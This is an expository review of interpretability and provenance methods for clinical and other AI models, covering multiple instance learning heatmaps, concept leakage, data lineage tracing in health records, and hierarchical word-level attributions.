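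The error rate jumped to 46.6% on images from the hospital's other type of scanner, which looked different. The map showed that the errors arose because the first network had interpreted the unfamiliar images as extra layers of retina. De Fauw and colleagues outlined tissue on 152 scans from that machine and retrained the first network, without changing the second. The system then made 4 errors in 116 cases (3.4%).

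A clinician can compare the map with the scan, but cannot work out by hand why a particular map leads to "urgent", because the second stage is also a neural network. De Fauw and colleagues also acknowledge that one label per point may not capture everything some diagnoses need. *iERM* (2023), a system that grades a membrane growing on the retina, also maps the tissue first, and was more accurate than a one-stage classifier.

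Shen, Han and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, built a similar-looking network for lung nodules, small growths that show up on CT scans. It displays five findings: how sharp the nodule's margin is, how round and how solid the nodule is, whether it contains calcium, and how clearly it stands out. Above them it displays a prediction of whether the nodule is malignant.

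Shen and colleagues used 4,252 radiologist annotations from a public collection of scans. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen malignant nodule above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.856, and the same network without the findings scored 0.847. Both scores measure agreement with radiologists' suspicions, because the collection had no confirmed diagnoses.

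Learning the findings seems to have helped the network a little. The final part of the network predicts malignancy from image features, which it receives directly through what researchers call a side channel, and from a hidden layer in the branch that produces each finding. The displayed findings are computed after those hidden layers and are not used in the prediction, so if a radiologist changed "poorly defined margin" to "sharp margin", the malignancy prediction would stay the same.

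Two of Shen and colleagues' own examples show how loosely the network's judgement is connected to its findings. The network got four of the five findings wrong for one nodule but still correctly called it benign, and it got all five right for another but wrongly called it malignant. Some findings were also unreliable overall, with an AUC of only 0.568 for roundness, compared with 0.930 for calcium. The display leaves out spikes and lobes on the nodule's edge, which doctors associate with malignancy, because their labels contained errors. The network could still have used them through the side channel.

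### Slides with one label and thousands of patches

All of these models need people to label findings or tissue. That is expensive for pathology slides, which contain thousands of patches, but hospital archives already hold a diagnosis for each slide. Multiple instance learning (MIL) uses only that diagnosis as the label. It treats the slide as a "bag" of patches, and the model learns which patches matter.

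*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) introduced the version that became standard. For each patch $j$, a network computes a list of features $z_j$ and an attention weight $a_j$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The slide's score is

$$
S = \varphi\Big(\sum_j a_j z_j\Big),
$$

where $\varphi$ is a final classifier. Developers usually display the weights as a heatmap, which looks like a link from the diagnosis down to the tissue.

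The heatmap does not show which way a patch pushed the score. Imagine that each $z_j$ is a single number, positive for tissue that looks like tumour and negative for tissue that looks benign, and that $\varphi$ leaves the sum unchanged:

| Patch | Attention $a_j$ | Feature $z_j$ | Contribution $a_j z_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, tumour | 0.45 | +2 | +0.90 |
| B, benign lookalike | 0.45 | −2 | −0.90 |
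| C, unremarkable | 0.10 | +1 | +0.10 |
| Slide score | | | +0.10 |

Patches A and B are equally bright on the heatmap, though A is evidence for cancer and B is evidence against it. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, give benign tissue that mimics cancer as a realistic example of B. They add that when there are several possible diagnoses, a patch's weight does not show which diagnosis the patch was relevant to.

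In this example, anyone could recover the direction by multiplying the two columns. That stops working when $\varphi$ is nonlinear. Suppose $\varphi$ passes on only the evidence above 1, so $\varphi(v) = \max(0, v - 1)$, and two patches supply 0.8 each. Together they give $\varphi(1.6) = 0.6$, but either one alone gives 0, so there is no obvious way to divide the 0.6 between them.

Attention heatmaps can also cause false alarms. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) found strong hot spots on slides that contained no tumour. This is hard to avoid because the colour scale ran from the lowest weight on each slide to the highest, so even a healthy slide had a brightest patch.

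In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) measured the problem using bags of handwritten digits, where the rule behind each label determines which digits support it and which count against it. In one task, standard attention scored 86.8 out of 100 at identifying the supporting digits, but 53.1 when the test covered supporting and opposing digits equally. Random weights scored about 31 on both tests.

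### Contributions that add up

Javed and colleagues fix this by moving the classifier inside the sum:

$$
S = \sum_j \varphi(a_j z_j).
$$

Each patch now has its own signed contribution to each possible diagnosis, and the contributions add up to the slide's score. A heatmap of the three patches would show +0.90, −0.90 and +0.10. In one real case, the model assigned a kidney tumour to the wrong subtype. The heatmap showed that the error came from a piece of adrenal gland, which the model had mistaken for that subtype, and that the model had recognised the actual tumour elsewhere on the slide.

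The patch contributions add up exactly to the slide's score, but subtracting one does not give the score the model would produce without that patch. If patch B is deleted, the remaining weights have to add up to 1 again, so A's rises from 0.45 to 0.82 and C's from 0.10 to 0.18. The new score is about 1.82, whereas subtracting B's contribution from the old score would have given 1.00.

An additive model also cannot represent evidence that counts only in combination. With the earlier threshold, two patches of 0.8 now give $\varphi(0.8) + \varphi(0.8) = 0$. In one of Chraki and colleagues' tasks, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. The additive model's AUC was 81.0 out of 100, against 85.7 for standard attention and 94.6 for a model in which the items in a bag can influence one another.

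On real slides, making the model additive lowers performance only slightly. Javed and colleagues found no substantial loss on three datasets. The AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.846 for detecting cancer in lymph nodes and fell from 0.946 to 0.941 for distinguishing two lung cancers. With a newer and much stronger feature extractor, Chraki and colleagues measured an AUC 0.005 to 0.03 lower for the additive model on four of five datasets, and practically no difference on the fifth. These differences are mostly within the variation between training runs.

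The stronger features may also have removed one of the additive model's advantages. In Javed and colleagues' test, additive heatmaps matched a pathologist's outlines of tumour better than attention heatmaps did (0.42 against 0.36, out of 1). In the newer comparison, the two kinds of model located tumour patches about equally well, at 93.4 and 93.2 out of 100. The sign of each contribution is still useful. On the digit task, additive contributions scored 76.8, compared with 53.1 for standard attention.

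Chraki and colleagues' own method did better still, at 89.7. It trains a second set of attention weights that must stay close to the first while changing the prediction, so the second heatmap marks evidence against the diagnosis. On real slides, it matched or beat standard attention on most measures. But the two heatmaps don't add up to the score, so they lack the additive model's guarantee.

*ReaMIL* (2026) measures the smallest number of slide patches that is enough for the diagnosis, because the most attended patches may not lead to the same prediction by themselves. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU and University of Cambridge achieve AI breakthrough in digital pathology* (2025) announced SMMILe, which learns from patient-level diagnoses and takes about a minute per slide to map where a tumour lies and which subtypes it contains.

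*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) criticises additive models because their contribution maps show where the evidence is but leave the pathologist to guess what the model detected there. *SI-MIL* (2023) had tried to supply this missing level of explanation by computing the slide's prediction as a weighted sum of measurements with a known meaning, such as properties of cell nuclei. Those measurements depend on another program that identifies the nuclei, so its mistakes carry over into them.

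In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025), a network finds recurring visual patterns and uses them as concepts. Users can intervene on these concepts, and accuracy on two datasets was comparable to that of leading multiple instance learning models. Finding concepts this way avoids a lot of labelling, but someone still has to decide what each pattern means, and the model may also use the pattern for something else.

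### Concept leakage

That risk exists even when people define the concepts in advance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates concepts such as tumour grade from a biopsy and uses them to recommend cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. Because training rewards correct recommendations, the model can learn to encode information about spread in the value for tumour grade. This is an example of concept leakage, in which a concept value carries information beyond the concept it names.

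For example, suppose the grade is a probability, and the screen shows "high grade" for anything above 0.5. The model gives 0.95 to high-grade tumours that seem to have spread and 0.80 to those that don't, and $f$ recommends treatment for metastatic cancer above 0.9. The screen correctly shows "high grade" for a patient with a 0.95 and another with a 0.80. If a pathologist who is certain of the second patient's grade raises the 0.80 to 1, $f$ switches to recommending treatment for metastatic cancer, though the pathologist has only confirmed what the screen already showed.

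The recorded link is accurate here, because the computation did use the grade value. But "high grade" describes only part of the information in that value, so the explanation a person reads is not faithful. The hidden information can be quite arbitrary. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) shows a model that recognised men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

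Parisini and colleagues define leakage with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. They distinguish two forms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{concepts-task leakage:} \quad & I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y),\\
\text{interconcept leakage:} \quad & I(\hat c_i; \hat c_j) > I(c_i; c_j).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first kind of leakage, a predicted concept contains more information about the final answer than the true concept does. In the second, it contains more information about another concept. Parisini and colleagues trained small models to output 1 if either of two concepts was present. When concept accuracy had little weight in training, the predicted values for the first concept matched the final answer more closely than they matched the concept itself. The same thing probably happened in Koh and colleagues' knee model with $\lambda =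 0.01$, since true values would have overwritten the extra information that $f$ had come to rely on. Parisini and colleagues found that their leakage scores strongly predict how models respond to corrections.

Besides weak concept training, they identify three causes: a concept list that omits something the task needs, concept values that can hold too much detail, and an $f$ of the wrong form.

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, as the two patients show, so researchers have proposed more direct tests. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts, since any excess must come from information outside those concepts. A model can still have leakage without any excess, because mistakes in its predicted concepts can cancel out the gain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* starts with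 the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether their predicted values reveal more about it than their true values do.

A model can have a low leakage score even if its concepts don't explain its output. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists energy-based models, which rate how well concepts and answers fit together, among the remedies for leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four architectures, with one training run each, and found a concepts-task leakage of 0.0017 for an energy-based model and 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. The energy-based model scored near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts contained no hidden information but didn't explain the output. A developer could detect this by changing the concepts and checking whether the output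 changes.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no and train $f$ only on human annotations. In the treatment example, 0.95 and 0.80 both become 1, which removes the hidden signal. Parisini and colleagues note that such "hard" models by definition cannot leak.

Koh and colleagues' bird models give an idea of the price. They did not set out to measure leakage, but their versions differ in how freely $f$ can use extra detail in the concept values:

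| Bird model | Error without corrections | Effect of correcting concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | Not possible |
| Joint, $f$ reads raw scores | 19.9% | No improvement |
| Joint, $f$ reads probabilities | 22.4% | Improvement |
| Independent | 24.0% | Improvement |

The models that respond well to corrections are less accurate without them. Leakage probably explains only part of this, because the independent model's $f$ was trained on perfect annotations and then received imperfect predictions. Koh and colleagues also suspect that converting scores to probabilities made training harder. On the knee X-rays, the independent model's error was only slightly higher than the joint model's (0.435 against 0.418) and no higher than the ordinary network's. The loss of accuracy seems to depend mostly on whether the concepts cover what the task needs.

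If the named concepts don't cover all the relevant information, a hard bottleneck prevents leakage but leaves the missing information out of the decision. The treatment model would recommend the same thing whether or not the cancer had spread. The better remedy is to add a concept for metastases, along with the body scan that reveals them. The survey describes a simpler option, which is to add unnamed concepts. These can carry the extra information so that it doesn't have to leak into the named ones, but part of the output then depends on numbers that nobody can interpret.

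Concept embeddings favour accuracy instead. They replace each concept's single number with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to how likely the concept is. These models often match ordinary networks, but Parisini and colleagues attribute most of their performance to extra information about the task. *Measuring What Matters* found that embedding models have nearly twice the concepts-task leakage of an ordinary bottleneck (0.0982). Correcting a concept only selects one of the two lists, and the network computed both from the image, so the hidden information remains after the correction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that embeddings may be less interpretable than the models they were meant to improve.

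*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that a model with a side channel that bypasses its concepts can become substantially less accurate when restricted to the concepts alone. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* tries to limit leakage by fixing in advance which concepts may influence which others and which may influence the answer.

A dementia test that clinics already use combines coarse scores with hand-written rules. Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues (2026), in *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations*, describe how patients draw a clock on a tablet and recall three words while software extracts about 2,000 features of their pen strokes and speech. Clinicians see scores, such as 0 to 3 for the words and 0 to 2 for the clock, but not the features themselves. The rules compute recommendations from readable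 elements like these scores.

A doctor therefore can't find out why the software gave a clock 1 point, but can look at the drawing, play back the recording and override the score. The doctor can check whether the drawing supports the score without knowing how the software reached it. Five neurologists reviewed 21 of the reports and rated all the recommendations for cognitive impairment as appropriate. Several of the study's authors work for the test's manufacturer, Linus Health, although the neurologists had no ties to it.

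## From a computed value back to the records behind it

Many clinical models use numbers calculated from a patient's records, such as a count of hospital visits or an average breathing rate. A finding based on such a number can be easy to read but hard to check, because the number doesn't show which records went into it. In *A Roadmap for Automating Lineage Tracing*, Luo (2021) proposes a way for clinicians to get from the number to those records with one click.

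### Two visits among a hundred encounters

Luo's example is a model that predicts emergency visits and hospital stays for asthma. For one high-risk patient, the explanation is a rule that the patient had 2 asthma-related emergency visits in the past 12 months and an average breathing rate above 25 and at most 28 breaths a minute. A clinician might want to know how recent the visits were, how far apart they were, and what the main diagnosis was each time. Finding out by hand can mean searching more than 100 encounters from that year, and the record system's search function often can't identify which emergency visits were related to asthma.

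A database query produced the 2. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```sql
SELECT patient_id,
  SUM(CASE WHEN type = 'emergency' THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS emergency_visits,
  SUM(CASE WHEN type = 'inpatient' THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS inpatient_stays
FROM encounter
WHERE date >= one_year_ago
  AND encounter_id IN
    (SELECT encounter_id FROM diagnosis WHERE code LIKE 'J45%')
GROUP BY patient_id
```

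Diagnosis codes for asthma begin with J45, so the part in brackets finds the encounters with an asthma code. Among those from the past year, the query adds 1 for each emergency visit and 0 for anything else. It counts inpatient stays the same way.

To recover the rows, Luo adapts a technique by the database researchers Cui and colleagues, which keeps the query's filters but removes the step that collapsed many rows into one number. It takes four steps:

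1. Delete the other features that the query computes, here the inpatient stays.
2. Turn the conditional sum into a filter. Otherwise the trace would include every asthma-related encounter, because each outpatient visit contributed a 0 to the sum.
3. Remove the sum and the grouping, restrict the query to this patient, and keep only the columns worth showing. The encounter table often has more than 100 columns, and Luo keeps four: date, department, provider and facility.
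4. Add helpful columns that the calculation never used, here the primary diagnosis, and sort the rows with the newest first.

The result is a query that returns rows instead of a count:

```sql
SELECT date, primary_diagnosis, department, provider, facility
FROM encounter
WHERE patient_id = this_patient
  AND type = 'emergency'
  AND date >= one_year_ago
  AND encounter_id IN
    (SELECT encounter_id FROM diagnosis WHERE code LIKE 'J45%')
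ORDER BY date DESC
```

In Luo's example, it finds two visits to the same hospital, one on 12 October 2020 for a viral infection and one on 8 February 2020 for fainting. Neither has asthma as its primary diagnosis, but both count because each has an asthma code further down its list of diagnoses. Luo leaves that code out of the display, reasoning that users will expect every visit listed there to be asthma-related. That seems like a mistake here, because the code is the only evidence that the fainting visit belongs in the count.

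The right display depends on the feature. For the highest blood pressure of the year, Luo would sort readings by value instead of date, and for the number of distinct medications, show only the latest order for each drug. Developers would have to make many of these choices by hand, once per feature. The software would then attach a link to each finding and run the stored query when a clinician clicks the link, ideally in under a second.

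This approach stores the query, not the rows. If someone corrects a diagnosis code between the prediction and the click, the clinician could find one visit listed under a count of 2. Saving the rows at the time of the calculation would avoid that but take more storage. *Datalog with First-Class Facts* (2024) describes the same trade-off and notes that some uses, such as debugging, need the provenance of only a few rows.

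Luo's software finds its rules by searching the training data for patterns associated with a bad outcome, separately from the model that makes the prediction. It then shows any rule that fits the patient and the predicted outcome. A clinician could confirm both visits behind the count and still not know whether the model used them, so the recorded link to the visits does not make the explanation faithful to the model.

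Luo's article is a proposal and roadmap, and it reports no user evaluation. Luo had not yet built the tracing module and expected the detailed design and programming to take several people multiple years. Luo also knew of no formal study of how tracing in any system of this kind affects people's analysis and decisions, because database researchers had assumed that tracing helps.

### Why-provenance and where-provenance

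Database researchers distinguish two main ways to trace a value. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) credits both to Buneman and colleagues (2001). Why-provenance consists of sets of inputs that suffice to produce an output, and each such set is a "witness". Where-provenance is the one place in the input from which a value was copied. (Luo uses the term "where-lineage" for the source rows, which are closer to why-provenance.)

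Suppose the asthma patient had only these four encounters, with invented breathing rates:

| Row | Date | Type | Asthma code | Breaths per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 February | Emergency | Yes | 28 |
| B | 9 October | Outpatient | No | 24 |
| C | 12 October | Emergency | Yes | 27 |
| D | 20 December | Outpatient | No | 25 |

A model might use four kinds of value computed from them:

| Value | Rows behind it (why) | Cell it was copied from (where) | Usefulness of the trace |
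|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma-related emergency visits: 2 | A and C | None | High: a few relevant rows |
| Latest breathing rate: 25 | D | Last cell of row D | High: one exact cell |
| Average breathing rate: 26 | A, B, C and D | None | Low with hundreds of readings |
| One number in a learned embedding | A, B, C and D | None | Very low: no readable meaning |

The count and the average have no where-provenance because neither number appears in the input. *Provenance Traces* (2008) formalises this by attaching a label to each input cell, which a copied value keeps, while a sum gets an empty label. Where-provenance is most useful for finding typing errors. If the 25 should have been 15, the trace identifies the cell to correct.

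Why-provenance is harder to define for calculated values. The query averaged all four rows to get 26, but rows A and B alone also average 26, as do C and D, so either pair is literally sufficient to produce the result. *Language-integrated provenance* (2016) notes that many subsets of a database can be sufficient in this sense, including the whole database, which is partly why several definitions exist. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) singles out minimal witnesses, which contain only necessary rows. Minimal witnesses work well for many queries, but for an average it makes more sense to trace the result to every row the query averaged.

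The latest value has a different weakness. Row D is enough to produce the 25, but it does not prove there was no later reading. If another clinic took a reading in late December and never sent it, the trace would look the same.

### Averages and learned features

*VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that deals with the problem of too many rows. The system explains predictions of complications after heart surgery in children. Monitors record the patient's pulse and other vital signs throughout the operation. The clinician first sees groups of features, then single features such as the average pulse, then the original readings as a line chart. Each feature has an attribution score, and a group's score is the sum of its features' scores. The software records the links from features to readings by storing the path of each calculation.

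To find the influential readings in a long series, VBridge slides a window along it, replaces the readings in the window with a smooth line, and recalculates the feature. If this lowers an average pulse of 120 to 114, those readings get an influence of $(120-114)/120 = 0.05$. VBridge then highlights the periods with unusually high influence. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on the feature rather than the prediction because removing a few of several thousand readings would barely change the prediction. The highlight therefore shows which readings changed the average, while the attribution score estimates how much the average contributed to the prediction.

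Six clinicians helped Cheng and colleagues design VBridge, and four of them later gave feedback on the finished system, two after working through a patient's case. One clinician, looking at a two-month-old's records, noticed that the pulse dropped suddenly around 2:30 pm and thought a rescue then had probably caused a build-up of lactate. Most of the periods that VBridge highlighted came later, while a pump was doing the work of the heart and lungs. The clinician could see this disagreement only because the readings were available, but still judged the prediction trustworthy. All four clinicians praised the system, but they had helped to design it, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether it made anyone's decisions more accurate.

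Raw readings can also be wrong. During development, an apparent cardiac arrest turned out to come from a faulty sensor.

None of this helps much with learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a record without anyone assigning them a meaning. They have no description, such as "asthma-related emergency visits", that a developer could use to decide which rows to show. Luo excludes such features, and Cheng and colleagues expect their system to be less effective for them. A language model's summary of clinical notes is similarly hard to trace, since there is no query to reverse.

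Researchers can still record which data a network learned from. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) presents FG-Trac, which follows each training example through the stages of a machine-learning pipeline. The paper distinguishes this record from an influence score, which measures an example's effect but does not record what happened to it. However, a record that the network trained on a patient's data does not show what the network learned from that data.

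### Links lost in conversion

Luo suggests that developers could share tracing queries by writing them for OMOP, a standard format into which many health systems convert their records. The trace would then end at the converted copy. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined published conversions of records from 100 patients and found that the OMOP version had no field for the source row. A version in another format, MEDS, kept an identifier for 95.2% of events but not the name of the table that identifier belonged to. Yang and colleagues' converter kept the source file and row for every event, but it translated hospital codes into standard terms for only 18.9% of its OMOP rows, compared with 98.3% in the published version.

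Their converter also stores when each piece of information became available. In one example, staff took a blood sample about 40 hours after a patient's admission, and the result arrived at about 48 hours. A model making a prediction at 44 hours should not use that result, although the sample already existed.

Yang and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by predicting, six hours after admission, which of 131,007 patients would die by the day after discharge. When they timestamped every diagnosis from the hospital stay at admission, the model's AUC was 0.965. The same model scored 0.642 when given only the information available at six hours, while a model trained on correctly timed records scored 0.829. Every backdated diagnosis could have traced to a genuine row in the hospital's database, so a clinician checking the trace would have found nothing wrong unless the trace also showed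 when the row became available.

Many hospitals don't record when data became available. In one of Yang and colleagues' three datasets, the converter had to assume this time for 99.8% of timed events. They tested the converter on data and on deliberately planted faults, but not with users.

Tracing can also follow individual values rather than whole rows. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a way to record where those values came from as a program cleans and combines data for training.

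### Rule traces in decision support

Once a program has reliable values, it may apply rules to them, as MYCIN did. *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research* (Curcin, 2016) describes a diagnostic tool for family doctors that saves a record of each recommendation as a graph. The nodes are pieces of data, processes, and the people or software responsible for them. An auditor can trace a recommendation back to the comparison that produced it, and from there to the patient's symptoms and the clinical evidence the tool compared them with.

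An auditor can also follow the graph in the other direction, from a rule to every decision that used it. A hospital needs to do this if a rule turns out to be harmful, and Curcin calls it taint analysis. Luo's reversed queries don't provide this, because they start from one patient's value. The tool was a prototype, and Curcin left a formal evaluation of the provenance system for later.

A trace can also record which measurements were never taken. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) presents an engine that does this for dengue, malaria and influenza. An existing program first uses a knowledge graph, a network of medical facts, to score how well a patient's data match each disease. The engine then applies fixed rules to those results and stores the premises, conclusion and reason for each step. It produced 33,867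 traces, one per disease for each of 11,289 patients.

For each clinical feature, the engine keeps separate whether anyone observed it, how completely the system represents it, and how strongly it matches the disease. One patient had a white-cell measurement that did not match dengue and no result from NS1, a blood test for the dengue virus. The white-cell measurement was observed but contributed no evidence, while the NS1 result was unobserved. The engine can recommend a test only for an unobserved feature, and only if a written policy lists that test.

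Das and colleagues tested how much this distinction matters on 90 traces from 30 patients. When they reran the rules with unobserved, non-matching and partly represented features all treated as missing, the recommended actions changed in 20 traces. In ten of those, the engine recommended rest and fluids instead of urgent review. Those patients had signs of concentrated blood, a warning sign in dengue. The system had represented this feature only partly, so treating it as missing switched off the warning rule.

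Das and colleagues checked fidelity by comparing six numbers in every trace with the corresponding numbers in the results, and all 203,202 pairs matched. This proves that the engine copied the scores correctly, but not that the scores are right. A separate check found 12,117 cases, 0.71% of the total, in which one sheet listed a feature as observed and another listed it as missing. The engine relies on the first sheet, but a program that read the second could make the mistake the design tries to prevent.

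Some steps store at most eight features, so the traces are not complete proofs. Two clinician coauthors reviewed the recommendation policy, but nobody tested the explanations on users. The audited runs took roughly 15 to 85 seconds per patient, far longer than Luo's one-second target.

### A benchmark score with sources

The value at the top of a trace can also be an AI model's score. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians write 1,536 test items and break the expected answers into 6,411 scoring criteria. A reader can trace a model's score to a criterion, then to the medical claim behind it, the version of the guideline that supports the claim, and the exact passage.

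The ten models tested earned 97.5% to 99.7% of the points for recalling guidelines, but only 18.2% to 44.7% for interpreting real laboratory reports. The criteria help explain the second result. Models averaged 16.5% of the points for matching a case to evidence and 36.6% for applying it. To earn the matching points, an answer had to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose points, and a reader could not tell this from the total alone.

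The link from an answer to its points depends on an automated grader. On 1,296 judgements of one model's answers, the grader agreed well with the majority of three physicians (an average F1 score of 0.930). It agreed less on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, the question on which the physicians also disagreed most with one another. Physicians wrote the criteria and checked the grader, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether readers use the links or understand the scores better with them.

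### Logs of robots and software agents

A robot's logs pose the same problem of too much evidence. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation system for a home robot that can deliver objects, ask people for help and recommend pizzas. Each of the robot's five software modules has its own explainer. When someone asks why the robot didn't bring the coffee, a selector checks whether the plan or any skill failed. If one did, the selector picks the explainer for the corresponding module. If nothing failed, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question.

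Love and colleagues staged 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a robot still plugged into its charger, and varied the tasks and questions to get 180 cases. HEXAR gave the correct cause without any false statements in 93% of them. A single language model with access to the same information did so in 66%. A third version, which ran all five explainers and merged their answers, did so in 67%. It gave the correct cause in 92% of cases but added something false in 32%. For example, when the robot was charging, this version also reported a nonexistent fault in the plan.

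The situations favored HEXAR because each mainly involved one module, and HEXAR's selector always picks exactly one. It would probably do worse when two modules fail together. Three of the authors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, but Love and colleagues left user studies for future work. HEXAR also answers in a sentence and offers no way to see the log entries behind it.

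*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. BDI agents are software agents that developers design in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The framework turns an agent's log into accounts at three levels: program events for developers, beliefs and goals for designers, and everyday tasks for end users. At each level, one function links an event to its cause, such as an action to the intention that led to it. Other functions build higher-level events from those below. The prototype so far covers only the developer and designer levels, and Yan and colleagues report no tests with people.

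## Breaking a prediction into groups of words or image regions

A database query or a robot's log contains the steps that a trace needs, but a neural network that classifies a film review as negative has no readable steps between the words and the classification. Researchers have to estimate them by finding groups of words, or regions of an image, that the network seems to treat as units, and giving each one an attribution score.

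*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduces agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds such a hierarchy from the bottom up. ACD scores single words first, then merges them into longer phrases until it reaches the whole sentence.

### Scoring a phrase inside a network

The scores come from contextual decomposition, which follows one phrase through the network. At each layer $i$, it splits the output $g_i$ into a part due to the phrase, $\beta_i$, and a part due to everything else, $\gamma_i$:

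$$
g_i(x) = \beta_i + \gamma_i .
$$

The phrase's score is the value of $\beta$ after the last layer.

A typical layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$. The weights apply to each part separately, which gives $u = W\beta_{i-1}$ for the phrase and $v = W\gamma_{i-1}$ for everything else. Singh and colleagues divide the constant in proportion to the sizes of $u$ and $v$:

$$
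\beta_i = u + \frac{|u|}{|u| + |v|}\, b .
$$

The rest of the constant goes to $\gamma_i$. The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Here the phrase gets what the ReLU would output for the phrase alone, and $\gamma$ gets the difference:

$$
\beta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}).
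$$

Suppose that in one unit of the network the phrase contributes 2, the other words contribute −3, and the constant is 0.5. The phrase gets two fifths of the constant, which raises its contribution to 2.2, and the other words get the rest, which brings theirs to −2.7. The total is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0. The phrase still keeps its 2.2, and the other words get −2.2 so that the two contributions sum to 0. A word like "good" can therefore have a positive score even in a sentence that negates it.

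One decomposition takes about as much computation as running the network once.

### Merging words into phrases

Singh and colleagues illustrate the merging with the phrase "not very good". Here are some invented scores for it, where positive numbers mean praise:

| Words | Score |
|---|---|
| not | −0.3 |
| very | +0.2 |
| good | +1.5 |
| very good | +2.4 |
| not very good | −1.9 |

The three words add up to +1.4, but the phrase scores −1.9. "Not" would need a score of −3.6 for the sum to match, although it is almost neutral by itself. Its effect depends on the words it negates, so no list of separate word scores can show how the words combine to produce the phrase's score.

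ACD starts with the highest-scoring word, "good", and tries adding each neighbouring word. It ranks every extension by how much the score changes, which Singh and colleagues call the interaction. Adding "very" raises the score by 0.9, so "very good" enters the hierarchy next. Adding "not" lowers it by 4.3, so that merge comes last. The hierarchy shows that the network scored "very good" as strongly positive and that "not" reversed this. For images, ACD merges neighbouring patches in the same way.

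In one film review, the network correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase, about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. It made a mistake only when it combined the two phrases, and so classified the review as positive. In a photograph of ice hockey, a network recognised the puck partly from the player's skates. Singh and colleagues note that relying on the skates may be reasonable for that collection of photographs but undesirable elsewhere.

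### Testing the hierarchy on people

Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class to judge from explanations which of two models was more accurate. One model was a damaged copy of the other. For film reviews, the damage lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed two predictions, and each model was right about one of them, so the students could not choose based on which model had the correct answer.

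On film reviews, the students did significantly better with ACD than with two older attribution methods, but not significantly better than with contextual decomposition alone, which uses the same kind of score without the hierarchy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the students beat guessing only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods was only suggestive (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). On handwritten digits, ACD was no better than the rest. The study is therefore weak evidence that the hierarchy itself helps people.

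The students also ranked the explanations by how much they increased trust in a model, and ACD came first by a significant margin on film reviews and photographs. But all the predictions in this part were correct. An explanation that increases trust in correct predictions might also increase trust in wrong ones, which would cause over-reliance.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, found a problem with the scores. The share of the constant $b$ that a phrase gets depends on $\gamma$, so its score changes with the rest of the sentence. This makes it hard to tell how much of an effect comes from combining two phrases, because each phrase's own score already includes some influence from the other. Jin and colleagues instead replace the neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model, mask the phrase $p$, and average the change in the network's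 output $s$:

$$
\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[s(\hat x) - s(\hat x \setminus p)\big],
$$

where $\hat x$ is the sentence with new words around the phrase. They tested this on BERT, a language model, using film reviews in which people had rated every phrase. Their scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings, compared with 0.37 for ACD.

That result shows that the new scores match how people interpret a phrase, but not that they are faithful to the model, since BERT may process some phrases differently. Another limitation is that the averaging estimates a phrase's usual effect in similar sentences, while someone tracing a single decision wants to know its effect in that particular sentence.

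### Owen values, which add up

Unlike ACD, methods that start from the Shapley value guarantee that the scores of the parts sum to the score of the whole. Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a team's winnings among its members. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the sentence's words one at a time.

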